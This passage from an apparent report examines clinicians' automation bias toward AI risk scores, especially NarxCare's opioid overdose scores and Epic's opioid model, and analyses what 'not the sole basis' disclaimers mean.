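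Sixty patients is a small sample. With the working drug, a typical physician treated about 27 patients from one group and 17 from the other. In groups that small, recovery rates would differ by 15 percentage points or more roughly 30% of the time by chance alone, so a physician who began with some faith in the classification could reasonably keep part of it. The small sample does not excuse the belief in a useless drug, which the instructions had described as unproven. Because the scale had no values below zero, chance errors could raise the average rating above zero, but not plausibly to 47.

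It is less certain that the physicians deferred to the label because it came from an AI. Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern in an earlier study of internet users, without explicitly describing the classification as AI-based. In the first experiment with physicians, neither their general attitudes to AI nor their trust in this system predicted how often they gave the drug. Perhaps any official-looking label would have had the same effect. The task was also artificial, because the physicians knew nothing about a patient except the label. On a ward they would have a history, test results and the patient in front of them. They also did not know whether anyone had validated the AI, though the researchers think many probably assumed someone had.

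### Clinicians who withstand bad advice

Other experiments have found weaker effects or none. Ziadeh and Knoche's 2025 survey counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online crowd workers, who had no relevant expertise and had reason to finish quickly, for tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The three studies that found automation bias in experts doing realistic work had much weaker evidence of it. The four that found no automation bias also tested experts on suitable tasks. Ziadeh and Knoche therefore suspect that many participants in the other studies had no incentive to check the advice properly.

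This is probably part of the explanation, but we can learn little about the size of an effect by counting studies, and few of the studies were realistic. The clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues were also experts on a familiar kind of problem, and their accuracy fell by 11 points. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography, wrong AI feedback reduced participants' accuracy by only 4.8 points, while correct feedback raised it by 13.4.

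Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) found that clinicians can also do much better than the advice they receive. Their study, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 US critical-care physicians complicated sepsis cases based on real patients. The physicians planned the next four hours of treatment by choosing from 14 to 16 combinations of fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Five specialists had already rated every option without seeing the AI's advice, and the researchers counted the top-rated ones as optimal.

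Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment made an optimal choice 56.3% of the time, clearly more often than the 31.8% they would have reached by always following the recommendation. Without AI, the figure was 47.1%. The difference between 47.1% and 56.3% could be due to chance, so the study did not establish that the AI helped.

They seem to have managed this by adapting the advice. A physician might, for instance, accept the AI's plan for fluids but change the vasopressors. When the recommendation was poor, 38.8% chose a plan one step away from it, compared with 25.5% of physicians who had not seen it (a difference that could be due to chance). Those neighbouring plans were optimal far more often than plans further away. A few participants wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the patient, including one who "felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision".

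Physicians also showed signs of over-reliance. The share who chose exactly the AI's plan rose from 8.0% without the advice to 26.8% with it, and the rise was not clearly smaller when the advice was poor. Adapting a recommendation works only if a better option is close to it. A pharmacist deciding whether to dispense an opioid has fewer ways to partly follow a bad score.

### Who is most affected

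Inexperienced clinicians are usually more vulnerable to wrong scores. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written reports of 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of the percentage risk of cancer. Every case had two versions, one with a reasonable estimate and one with a badly wrong one, and each resident saw only one version of each case.

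The ten junior residents, who were in their first three years, recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was reasonable and 45.3% when it was wrong. For cancers, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. The ten advanced residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, were right in 90.7% of all cases with reasonable estimates and 89.3% with wrong ones. The advanced residents gave wrong estimates a median confidence rating of one out of five, while the junior residents gave them three. The junior residents gave reasonable estimates a four, so they had some doubts about the wrong ones, but they often followed them anyway.

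These results may overstate the protection that training gives. The wrong estimates differed from the reasonable ones by 33 to 80 percentage points, and a subtler error would be harder for anyone to notice. The residents also read descriptions written by a language model rather than looking at images, and each group had only ten people.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a similar pattern with real scans by comparing the same cases with and without AI. Of the scans on which the software raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable without AI and 23.3% when they saw the alarms. Among moderately experienced readers the figure fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, and among very experienced readers it stayed at 63.3%. The experiment had only nine readers. In the radiography study, students lost 9.6 points when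 the feedback was wrong, twice the loss among all participants.

Experience probably helps because someone who can solve the case alone has an answer to compare with the score. But experience is not reliable protection, as the very experienced radiologists' results with false mammogram categories show. The review that Vanderbilt University summarises found that experienced clinicians may gain less from AI support, but that results were inconsistent across studies.

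Much less is known about differences between professions. These experiments mainly tested doctors, with some nurse practitioners, physician assistants and students. Pharmacists and insurance reviewers, who may see a score just before they decide whether a patient gets treatment, did not take part.

Doctors may rely on a score most in difficult cases, where it may be least reliable. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people tend to rely more on AI when the evidence is mixed and no obvious sign points to an answer. Before their experiment, Sivaraman and colleagues tested the sepsis model on the records of 6,928 patients. Overall, its recommendations were associated with better outcomes than the original doctors' decisions, but this advantage disappeared among patients with abnormal results in several organ systems and among those for whom the plausible treatments varied widely.

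### Forecasts instead of diagnoses

Most of these experiments tested diagnosis, whereas most risk scores forecast future events. Ziadeh and Knoche note that most of the studies that found automation bias involved forecasts, and that forecasting may encourage it because the task is harder. But many of those studies used crowd workers, so it is unclear whether the task or the participants explain the bias.

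In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025), 51 US oncologists estimated how long three fictional patients with advanced lung cancer would live, then estimated again after seeing a prediction from a hypothetical algorithm. The researchers counted an estimate as accurate if it was within a third of the figure from a prognostic index, which they had updated for newer treatments. The share of accurate estimates rose by 20.9 percentage points from 54.9%. However, the rates at which the oncologists recommended palliative care or a conversation about the patient's wishes for future care changed by only about one percentage point.

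When the algorithm gave a survival time, it gave a range centred on the index's figure, so any oncologist who copied the range was accurate by definition. The improvement therefore shows that the prediction influenced the oncologists, but not that they used it critically. A wrong range might have misled just as many of them, but Parikh and colleagues did not test one. The form of the prediction also mattered, since telling oncologists only that a patient had, say, a poor prognosis compared with their other patients produced no clear improvement.

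*Impact of the VTE-PREDICT calculator on clinicians' decision making in fictional patients* also found that a forecast had little or no effect on decisions, in this case about how long to treat patients after a blood clot in a vein. The researchers suggest that many clinicians are used to basing decisions on the general risk of another clot rather than an individual patient's risk. One in ten participants did not find the calculator's risk estimates credible.

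A wrong forecast may therefore change what a doctor believes without changing the patient's care. In both experiments, however, clinicians had time to decide and information other than the score to rely on. A score has more influence when the software attaches an action to it, as the pop-up did in Vanderbilt's suicide-screening trial. Wrong diagnostic advice can also affect treatment. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), inaccurate AI reduced clinicians' accuracy in choosing treatments for respiratory failure from 62% to 50%.

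### From the vignette to the ward

No meta-analysis from 2025 or 2026 appears to have pooled the experiments on clinicians' automation bias. The closest is probably *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which combined studies of clinicians working with language models and concluded that the evidence was preliminary and depended heavily on context. Even a good pooled estimate would not show how far the results apply to ordinary care.

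The harm from over-reliance in a hospital depends on how often the score is wrong and how often a wrong score misleads the clinician. Experiments measure how often wrong scores mislead, and to do so they make wrong advice much more common than it may be in practice. Suppose a hospital's model behaves like Jabbour and colleagues' standard model for 95% of patients and like their biased model for the other 5%. Clinicians' accuracy would rise by 2.9 percentage points in the first group and fall by 11.3 in the second, a net gain of about 2.2 points. But if the model is biased against people over 80, the whole loss would fall on them, and the average would not show it.

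Sánchez describes MASAI, a breast screening trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women in Sweden's national programme to AI-supported reading or to the standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Cancers found between screenings were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, against 1.76). No one could have predicted these results from how radiologists responded to false BI-RADS categories in the experiment. The two findings are compatible, because a real system that is usually right can help overall even if radiologists often follow its mistakes, though the trial's totals cannot show how often they did.

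It is hard to say whether a wrong score is more likely to mislead a clinician on a ward than in a survey. Survey participants have no patient to examine and no colleague to ask, and nobody is harmed if they are careless. But they usually judge one case at a time, without interruptions, and they meet errors often enough to become suspicious, whereas a doctor may use a good score for weeks without noticing a mistake. In the Radiological Society of North America's 2023 press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, Thomas Dratsch argues that the repetitive nature of screening could make automation bias a concern in routine use.

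Clinicians on a ward also get poorer feedback than the physicians who tested the fictitious drug. If a patient flagged for sepsis receives antibiotics and stays well, the doctor usually can't tell whether the flag was a false alarm or the treatment worked. The physicians in the experiment saw clear results within seconds for 60 patients with the same disease, and most still believed the label.

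## What clinicians do with risk scores in real care

Evidence from real care concerns real patients, but it is weaker than evidence from vignette experiments, in which researchers plant wrong scores and count who accepts them. NarxCare is an especially useful case. It shows prescribers and pharmacists a patient's overdose score just before they decide whether the patient gets a medicine, and its maker, Bamboo Health, has repeatedly told clinicians not to decide on a score alone.

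The number of clinicians who see these scores is hard to establish. The count by Kabella and colleagues given earlier, 52 of 54 state and territorial programmes, is probably too high. Bamboo Health reports in its *NarxCare Frequently Asked Questions* that more than 20 states use NarxCare. The company runs the prescription databases of more than 40 states and territories, but not all of them use NarxCare, so some counts may have wrongly included those that use only the database. Five of the six major pharmacy retailers also use NarxCare.

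### What the three digits mean

NarxCare gives each patient three Narx Scores, for opioids (which it calls narcotics), sedatives and stimulants. Each runs from 000 to 999 and summarises how much of that type of drug the patient has received. According to Bamboo Health's *NarxCare User Manual* (2024), the software counts a patient's prescribers, pharmacies, doses and overlapping prescriptions over four periods, from the last two months to the last two years. It converts each count into a rank from 0 to 99 among patients in the state's database, then takes a weighted average. The last digit separately gives the number of active prescriptions. A patient with a score of 504 therefore ranks no higher than one with 500, but has four active prescriptions instead of none.

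The manual includes an example of a patient with 15 prescribers and six pharmacies in two years:

| Measure | Average rank | Weight | Rank × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribers | 77 | 1 | 77 |
| Pharmacies | 61 | 1 | 61 |
| Opioid dose | 84 | 3 | 252 |
| Sedative dose | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Overlapping prescriptions | 57 | 2 | 114 |
| Total | | 8 | 504 |

The average is 504 / 8, or 63. The patient has two active opioid prescriptions, so the score is 632.

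Doses account for half of Bamboo Health's score, and the other three measures make up the rest. A patient who takes a high dose from one doctor can therefore get the same middling score as a patient who gets small amounts from many doctors. Bamboo Health acknowledges this and tells clinicians to read the prescriptions to see which pattern applies. In another of its examples, a man with back pain has a score of 671 and 17 prescribers in a year, but he may simply attend a clinic with a large staff.

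The Overdose Risk Score also runs from 000 to 999, but it compares the patient with people who died of an unintentional overdose. It comes from a logistic regression with ten inputs, all from the prescription database.

| Input | Weight |
|---|---|
| Medicines for opioid use disorder | 30.4% |
| Number of "high-risk" prescriptions in the past year | 18.9% |
| Male sex | 15.8% |
| Number of pharmacies that supplied opioids or sedatives in the past year | 10.1% |
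| Age, with the most weight in middle age | up to 6.3% |
| Overlapping opioid or sedative prescriptions | 6.1% |
| More than six opioid prescriptions in the past year | 4.9% |
| Three other measures of opioid use | under 1% each |

The largest input is treatment for opioid addiction. Buprenorphine, a common drug for treating it, also counts as a high-risk prescription, so a patient in treatment can gain points twice. Sex and age can produce a substantial score on their own. In one of the manual's examples, a 56-year-old man scores 320 although his only controlled-drug prescription in the past year was for testosterone. It is unclear how the model learned to give sex so much weight, because Bamboo Health matched the people who had died to the comparison group by age and sex, which should have left little difference for the model to learn from.

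The score leaves out mental illness, diseases of the lung, liver and kidney, and even previous overdoses, because the prescription database doesn't record them. A doctor who knows that a patient overdosed last year has important evidence that the score lacks.

Clinicians usually see the scores before the evidence behind them. According to *NarxCare Overview*, a tutorial on the Texas database's website, the scores appear just below the header of the patient's report, above the graphs and the full list of prescriptions. Hospitals and pharmacies can also display the scores in their own record systems. Bamboo Health suggests looking at the Narx Scores early in a visit, when they could easily anchor the clinician's judgment.

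The overdose score also comes with a label of "below average", "average" or "above average". The company set the cut-offs at the 25th and 75th percentiles of about 3 million patients in one mid-Atlantic state. A quarter of those patients are therefore "above average", however low their risk of overdose.

### How well the scores perform

Bamboo Health reports that the overdose score has a precision, or positive predictive value, of 73%. A pharmacist could easily take this to mean that 73% of patients with high scores will die of an overdose. The real figure is far lower. The company also reports a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 73%, and those figures give a positive predictive value near 73% only if half the people in the sample have died:

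0.75 / (0.75 + 0.27) ≈ 0.74

The company tested the score in a second state on about 400 people who had died and 32,000 who had not. In a similar group, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce about 300 true flags and 8,600 false ones, a positive predictive value of 3.4%. If one patient in 1,000 died of an overdose, the positive predictive value would be about 0.3%.

Even those figures may be too favourable. For each range of scores, the manual also gives an odds ratio, which compares the odds of death in that range with the odds in the lowest range.

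| Overdose score | Odds ratio in the state used to build the model | Odds ratio in the second state |
|---|---|---|
| 000–199 | 1 | 1 |
| 200–299 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| 300–399 | 14.3 | 3.8 |
| 400–499 | 64.3 | 4.7 |
| 500–599 | 182.4 | 4.8 (all scores of 500 or more) |
| 600–699 | 370.9 | |
| 700–799 | 629.5 | |
| 800–999 | 841.3 | |

In the first state, the odds of death rose steeply with the score. In the second, a patient with a score of 550 was hardly more likely to have died than a patient with a score of 250. *Overdose Risk Score*, an older tutorial for an earlier version of the model, tells clinicians that the risk of death roughly doubles every 100 points, but in the second state the risk did not rise at anything like that rate above a score of 200.

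The counts behind the table also conflict with the advertised accuracy. In the second state, a cut-off of 300 flags 75% of the people who had died but also 64% of those who had not, a specificity of 36%. Of the people above that cut-off, 1.5% had died, compared with 1.3% of the whole sample. If patients in the same range count as ties, the AUC is about 0.84 in the first state and 0.58 in the second, which is little better than chance.

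Bamboo Health cautions that the second sample was small and included very few people who scored 500 or more. But many people scored between 200 and 499, and the score barely separated them. Illicit fentanyl may be part of the reason. The company built the model on deaths from 2013 to 2016 and tested it on data from 2017 to 2023, and by then many people were dying from drugs that no pharmacy had dispensed.

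Independent researchers have tested the Narx Score for opioids against a World Health Organization questionnaire about substance use, but not against overdoses (Cochran, Brown and colleagues, 2021, *Validation and Threshold Identification of a Prescription Drug Monitoring Program Clinical Opioid Risk Metric*). The participants were adults collecting opioid prescriptions at 19 pharmacies of a national chain. The score had a false positive rate of 17% and a false negative rate of 13%. False positives were most common among patients with worse pain and among those who were widowed, retired, on leave or disabled.

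Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was 0.35. Its formula is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For example, if a score and a questionnaire agreed on 70% of patients and would agree on 54% by chance, kappa would be (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35, which researchers usually call poor to fair.

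Bamboo Health's *Peer-Reviewed Study Validates NarxCare as Effective Patient Screening Solution for Opioid Risk* presents this result as support for using NarxCare as an "initial universal" screener. That reading is defensible if clinicians respond to a high score by asking more questions. The study does not support refusing a prescription based on a high score, and it provides no evidence about the overdose score because it tested a different one.

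When McElfresh and colleagues reviewed the evidence on the overdose score in 2023, no study had measured its effect on overdoses, deaths, prescribing or referrals, so nobody had established whether it helps or harms patients. They found three public studies of its accuracy, on small groups of patients in Ohio, Indiana and Michigan. In those studies, the score did about as well as simpler checklists of warning signs. Two years later, Kabella and colleagues still described the clinical impact of such tools as unclear.

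### What Bamboo Health tells clinicians to do

Bamboo Health's slide deck *NarxCare & the Overdose Risk Score* (2023) includes the usual statement that clinicians should not use the score as "the sole basis to grant or deny a patient medication". A similar sentence about "sole justification" appears in the manual at least nine times, often in a caution box.

*About NarxCare*, a patient leaflet written by Appriss Health (renamed Bamboo in 2021) and hosted by the Florida Department of Health, goes further. It says the scores are "NOT intended to be a basis for any clinical decision" and that doctors and pharmacists should rely on the prescription records instead. If one of them refuses a prescription because a score is too high, the leaflet advises the patient to ask what in the records caused concern.

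Yet the company has also published sheets that link scores to treatment decisions. Appriss Health's *Explain these Narx Scores* (2019) divides the scores into ranges and suggests actions for each. For scores above 650, clinicians should discuss any overlapping medicines with the patient and consider reducing the dose or stopping some of the medicines. They might also consider restricting a patient who uses several pharmacies to one. On the same sheet, the company tells clinicians that a worrying score "should trigger a discussion, not a decision", and repeats the "sole justification" disclaimer at the end.

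*Explain Overdose Risk Score*, a guidance sheet on the Nevada database's website, matches the overdose score to daily opioid doses so that clinicians can apply federal advice about doses. A score of 450 to 650 corresponds to a dose at which doctors should consider prescribing naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. The method matches scores to doses across a population, so about as many patients should exceed the score as exceed the dose, but they need not be the same patients. *Identify Patients at Risk for Opioid Overdose* (2018), a newsletter item for North Carolina pharmacists, nevertheless says that patients who score 650 or more "have" a daily dose above the equivalent of 90 milligrams of morphine. A pharmacist who believed this would infer a patient's actual dose from a statistical comparison.

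Bamboo Health continued to give mixed messages after McElfresh and colleagues criticised its guidance as contradictory. Its *NarxCare Fact Sheet* (2023) states that the overdose score gives no treatment directive, but also that NarxCare helps clinicians identify patients who need a "dose taper and/or naloxone". Giving naloxone to someone who never needs it does little harm, whereas forcing a patient off a long-term opioid can cause severe pain and is associated with a higher risk of overdose.

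Bamboo Health has also changed how it describes the score. In the 2023 slides, it called the score an indicator of the likelihood of an unintentional overdose death. In its current FAQ, it says the score does not predict overdose death and only shows how a patient's record resembles those of people who died. A busy pharmacist who sees a high number beside the words "Overdose Risk Score" is unlikely to notice the difference.

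### Reports of refused prescriptions

Several patients say clinicians have refused them pain medicine because of these scores. KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication* reports the case of Elizabeth Amirault, who has chronic pain from several conditions. In August 2022, she was at a hospital in Fort Wayne, Indiana, waiting for a scan before a hip replacement. She recalled a nurse practitioner telling her, "Your Narx Score is so high, I can't give you any narcotics."

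In UNC Media Hub's *Pain Patients Cry For Help Amid Opioid Crisis*, another patient says a doctor told her he could not prescribe her pain medicine because an algorithm had identified her as a high overdose risk. Kabella and colleagues cite similar accounts from a 2021 *WIRED* article about women with endometriosis and other painful conditions, and they call the reports anecdotal. They also cite testimony from a senior pharmacy director in a 2021 opioid trial, who feared that pharmacists would make "knee-jerk" decisions based solely on the score. The testimony expresses a relevant expert's concern but does not document actual cases.

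If the patients remember correctly, at least some clinicians have used a score in the way Bamboo Health tells them not to. But the accounts can't show how often this happens. Journalists look for patients with a grievance, so they are unlikely to interview patients who got their medicine despite a high score. Many patients who lost their medicine may never have heard of the score.

It is also hard to know whether the score caused a particular refusal. "Your score is too high" is easier to tell a patient than "I don't trust you", and a clinician may say it after deciding for other reasons. Amirault had been refused the same drug before without anyone mentioning a score. When the Alaska Department of Commerce (2021) surveyed prescribers who used the state's database, the most common reasons they gave for refusing were overlapping prescriptions, several prescribers, or a dangerous combination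 of drugs. These are largely the same facts that go into the scores, and a doctor could refuse because of them without looking at a score. To isolate the score's effect, researchers would need to compare how often similar patients are refused with and without a score.

Bamboo Health replies that the decision remains with the clinician. It says NarxCare is one part of a broader process, and that patients who think a clinician has wrongly refused them can talk to the clinician or contact the state's database administrator or medical board. The company may be right about who is responsible, but its reply doesn't address whether the display makes refusals more likely. It could help answer that question by publishing data on what happens to prescriptions after clinicians see different scores.

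The company's objections to claims about the score's inputs are better supported. Oliva (2022) writes in the law review article *Dosing Discrimination* that the software draws on court records and on criminal and sexual trauma histories. Bamboo Health denies that NarxCare has ever contained such data, and the ten inputs in the current manual all come from prescription records. The company also points out that race and insurance status are not inputs, but leaving them out doesn't guarantee equal treatment. A patient without a regular doctor may see several prescribers because no single practice will take her on, and this will raise her Narx Score.

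Oliva's argument about law enforcement matters more for understanding why clinicians might follow the score. The Drug Enforcement Administration, the federal agency that polices controlled drugs, uses prescription databases to look for clinicians who supply too much. Its investigations can end with a doctor or pharmacist losing their licence or going to prison, so Oliva doubts that clinicians' reliance on the scores is truly voluntary.

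Interviews with pharmacists give this some support. Pain News Network's *Are Rx Drug Databases 'Trojan Horses' for Law Enforcement?* describes the sociologist Elizabeth Chiarello's interviews with 118 pharmacists in six states. Many felt pressure to help the police identify suspicious prescriptions, and Chiarello concluded that pharmacists had become more comfortable turning away patients they thought undeserving. After an agent gave her his card, one pharmacist in Mississippi began calling the agency whenever she spotted a fake prescription. The interviews concerned prescription databases in general, so they do not show what the scores add.

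A pharmacist may read the whole record, conclude that the score is wrong, and still refuse the patient because she is afraid of having to explain to an investigator why she dispensed an opioid to someone with a score of 700. This is not automation bias in the usual sense, and telling her that the score is often inaccurate would not remove her fear.

### Epic's opioid score

Epic, whose sepsis and deterioration scores appeared earlier, also has an opioid score that aims to identify primary care patients who will develop opioid use disorder or overdose. *External validation of Epic's Risk of Opioid Abuse and Overdose Model* (2026) tested it on 704,764 patients aged 18 to 75 in three health systems. The patients had visited primary care between April 2021 and December 2022 and had no existing diagnosis of opioid use disorder. The researchers checked whether each patient received that diagnosis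 or had an opioid overdose in the next 12 months.

| | Diagnosis or overdose | Neither |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 185 | 2,480 |
| Low risk | 2,177 | 699,926 |

The score missed 92% of the patients who went on to have a diagnosis or overdose, because Epic had set the threshold so high that only 0.4% of patients were flagged. Flagged patients were about 22 times as likely as the others to have a diagnosis or overdose, but only 6.9% of them had one. The score still ranked patients well, with an AUC of 0.815, which the researchers describe as excellent.

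In Filter's *Primary Care "Opioid Risk Scores" Poorly Predict Individual OD Risk*, Stephanie Hooker, one of the researchers, explains that Epic designed the score so that about one in ten flagged patients would have an event. The actual figure was 6.9%, not very far from that target. Hooker considers that too many false alarms for clinical practice, and finds the missed cases particularly concerning. Changing the threshold would reduce one of these problems but worsen the other. Hooker suspects that medical records lack some of the most useful information, such as a patient's social circumstances.

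A doctor could also easily overlook that the score excludes patients already diagnosed with opioid use disorder, many of whom are at high risk of overdose. The model excludes them because it treats the diagnosis as an event to predict. Hooker regards this as the main flaw in the design.

The researchers tested the score's accuracy, but not how doctors respond to it. The obvious danger is an omission error. A doctor who sees "low risk" may decide not to ask about drug use, yet nearly all the patients who later had a diagnosis or overdose had been rated low risk. The label isn't exactly false, since only about 0.3% of the patients with it had either outcome, but it gives the doctor very little information because the average for all patients was also about 0.3%.

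### Why clinicians act on some scores and ignore others

Clinicians also disregard scores. In the Vanderbilt trial described earlier, even when a pop-up window suggested assessing suicide risk, they did so in only 42% of visits.

Clinicians who ignored the alerts may have been right to do so. Each of the trial's 596 visits had an estimated risk of at least 2%, so about 12 suicide attempts would have been expected, but the researchers found no record of any. Either the model overestimated the risk for these patients or the hospital's records missed the attempts. In both cases, clinicians would have seen no bad consequences from ignoring the alerts.

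Repeated experience of this kind probably leads to alert fatigue. If each sepsis alert had an independent 4% chance of being correct, roughly the rate per score in the Boston-area study, the chance that a nurse's next 20 alerts were all false would be 44% (0.96 to the power of 20). The same patient often triggers several alerts, so runs of false ones could be longer. After such a run, she would probably take the next alert less seriously. That may reflect what she has learned about the system, but she could still miss a patient who has sepsis.

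A pharmacist who refuses to fill prescriptions for patients with high overdose scores doesn't get this kind of feedback, because the patients leave and the pharmacist never finds out whether the medicine would have been safe. If a patient later overdoses on street drugs, the score may seem to have been right, even if losing the prescription contributed to the overdose. False alarms can therefore reduce a nurse's trust in a sepsis score without reducing a pharmacist's trust in an overdose score.

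Acting on a score can also take more work for the nurse than for the pharmacist. A sepsis alert means examining the patient and ordering blood tests, so a tired nurse has a reason to dismiss it. The pharmacist can respond to a high score by simply refusing to fill the prescription. Refusing may also feel safer, since an investigator is more likely to ask about an overdose than about a patient left in pain. This would explain why people complain that pharmacists rely too much on their scores and that clinicians ignore sepsis alerts, even though most of the flags are false in both cases. The explanation fits the evidence, but no study here compared the two kinds of score directly.

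The action attached to a score may matter at least as much as its accuracy. The Veterans Health Administration has its own opioid risk score, STORM, which estimates the percentage risk of an overdose or suicide-related event. McElfresh and colleagues describe how its developers intended a very high score to lead to a review of the patient's case. The screen suggests ways to reduce the risk and shows who else is treating the patient. The score is less accurate for veterans who are older, female or not white, so some reviews will go to the wrong people. But an unnecessary review harms a patient much less than losing a medicine. Because the agency had defined in advance what clinicians should do with the score, researchers could run randomised evaluations of whether it changed care and outcomes.

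## What "not the sole basis" can mean

Bamboo Health's warning about its overdose score is a sole-basis statement, a sentence in a policy, label, contract or law saying that a score must not be the only ground for a decision. Whether a clinician has followed such a statement depends on what counts as a basis. Suppose a pharmacist sees a high overdose score and refuses to fill an opioid prescription. "The score was not the sole basis" could mean any of these:

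- Some other fact was present. The pharmacist's screen also showed the patient's age and past prescriptions.
- A person reviewed the case. The pharmacist refused the prescription, not the software.
- The pharmacist can give another reason, such as a request for an early refill.
- The score was not the weightiest ground. Something else counted for more.
- The decision would have been the same without the score.

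If the rule requires only that another fact be present, no decision could break it, because every patient has an age. Review by a person is a procedure, and a pharmacist can complete it whatever her reasons for the decision are.

A clinician can give a reason other than the score without having acted on it, so requiring another reason is less demanding than it sounds. *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* (Speaks, 2004) sets out the philosopher Donald Davidson's argument that a person can have one reason to do something but do it for another. The pharmacist may mention the early refill in her notes even though she would have overlooked it in a patient with a low score.

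The relative weight of a ground also doesn't determine whether it changes the decision. Suppose the pharmacist adds up points against dispensing and refuses at ten or more. If the patient's history contributes six points and the risk score five, the score is the lighter ground, but she would have dispensed the drug without it. If the history contributes ten points and the score twelve, the score is the heavier ground, but she would have refused on the history alone.

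In US law, something is a "but-for" cause if the outcome would have been different without it. The National Law Review's *'But-For' Causation Under Bostock* quotes the Supreme Court's test, which is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), a job discrimination case, the Court ruled that an employer can't escape liability just by citing some other factor that contributed to the decision. By contrast, a clinician complies with a sole-basis statement, read literally, as long as some other factor contributed to the decision.

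### An example with the score hidden

In a hypothetical case, a score flags 100 patients as high risk and clinicians refuse a drug to 97 of them, each time recording another reason. If the score had been hidden, the same clinicians would have refused it to 40 of these patients.

| | Refused with the score hidden | Given the drug with the score hidden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused with the score shown | 40 | 57 | 97 |
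| Given the drug with the score shown | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The score caused 57 of the 97 refusals. Yet an auditor who read all 97 records would find other facts, a clinician's decision and another reason in each, so no record would show the score as the sole basis. The auditor also couldn't tell whether the score was the reason that counted most, because clinicians don't record how much each reason counted.

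The table assumes that no patient got the drug because of the score. A patient could get the drug because of the score if, for example, a doctor was alarmed by the patient's history and then relaxed on seeing that the score was only just above the threshold. Only three patients got the drug, so this can have happened at most three times. If it happened three times, clinicians would have refused 37 patients with or without the score, and the score would have caused 60 refusals. The score therefore caused between 57 and 60 refusals, or 59% to 62% of the total. *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) derives limits of this kind for the general case and explains when the upper and lower limits are equal, for instance if the cause never works in the opposite direction.

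A hospital can't treat the same patients both with and without the score, but it could hide the score for a random half of flagged patients and compare the refusal rates. With enough patients, this would show roughly how many refusals the score caused, but not which ones. A patient couldn't use her record to prove that she was one of the 57, because it would look just like the records of the other 40.

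One could object that the cause of a decision doesn't matter if the reason in the record is good enough by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* describes a similar case that philosophers have argued about. A superstitious lawyer comes to believe from fortune-telling cards that his client is innocent. He then finds a sound argument for it in the evidence, but only his faith in the cards keeps him convinced. Keith Lehrer, who invented the case, thought the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman disagreed, because the lawyer believes in his client's innocence solely because of the cards.

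Even if Lehrer is right, the 57 refusals are harder to defend than the lawyer's belief. The clinicians would have given these patients the drug if they had known everything in the record except the score, so they evidently didn't think the other reasons were enough to justify refusing.

But some of the 57 refusals may have been correct. The score may have been right about those patients, or it may have led a clinician to a better reason. Suppose a high score makes a doctor search the old notes, where she finds that the patient overdosed last year. Without the score she would have prescribed the drug, so the score caused the refusal, but the overdose is her reason for it. To separate the two, she can ask what she would do if she learned that the score belonged to another patient. If she would still refuse because of the overdose, the score was only a prompt. This test resembles what *Epistemic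 basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) calls the dispositional account. Roughly, a belief rests on a reason if the person would tend to revise or drop the belief on losing that reason.

### Hard cases

An insurance reviewer might sign a list of refusals without opening the files. A person would then have handled each case, and the reviewer could later cite other facts in the files. If that counts as review, a "not the sole basis" statement permits nearly the same thing as automatic refusal. Review has to mean more than a signature, and the reviewer needs at least the time, information and authority to decide differently. *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (Hindi, 2025) reports that Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, told the Financial Times that human overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

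A doctor who finds the arguments for and against an opioid evenly balanced may use the score as a tie-breaker. The score then decides the case, even though it is only a minor ground for the decision. Forbidding this altogether would be odd, since evidence that could never change a decision would not be worth collecting. But if the doctor has 30 patients like this, the score decides all 30 cases, and "one factor among many" is a misleading description of its role.

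The influence is harder to see when the score changes how a doctor reads the rest of the chart. A note that a patient "ran out of tablets early" could mean misuse or badly controlled pain. After seeing "high risk", the doctor takes it to mean misuse and sincerely gives that as her reason for refusing the prescription. If she then learned that the score belonged to another patient, she might still refuse, because she now sees misuse in the note itself. Asking her what she would have decided without the score therefore doesn't reveal its effect, but comparing her decision with those of doctors who read the same note without a score could.

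Sometimes the other reason is already part of the score. A pharmacist refuses to fill a prescription, citing a high score and, as an independent reason, the patient's several prescribers, which may be why the score is high. Suppose the patient's odds of an overdose would otherwise be 1 to 99, and having several prescribers triples them to 3 to 99, a risk of about 3%. A score that takes this into account is already about 3%. If the pharmacist treats the prescribers as further evidence, she triples the odds again to 9 to 99, a risk of about 8%. If she would have refused because of the prescribers alone, the score made no difference. If she would have filled the prescription at 3% but refuses at 8%, she has refused because she counted one fact twice, and her record will list it as two grounds.

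The most difficult case for the rule is a doctor who knows that a score predicts overdoses better than she does and follows it even when she would have judged differently. In those cases, the score determines her decision. But her patients may be better off than if she trusted her own judgment, as the earlier comparison with a doctor who always follows a better score showed. A strict ban on following the score in this way would make some decisions worse.

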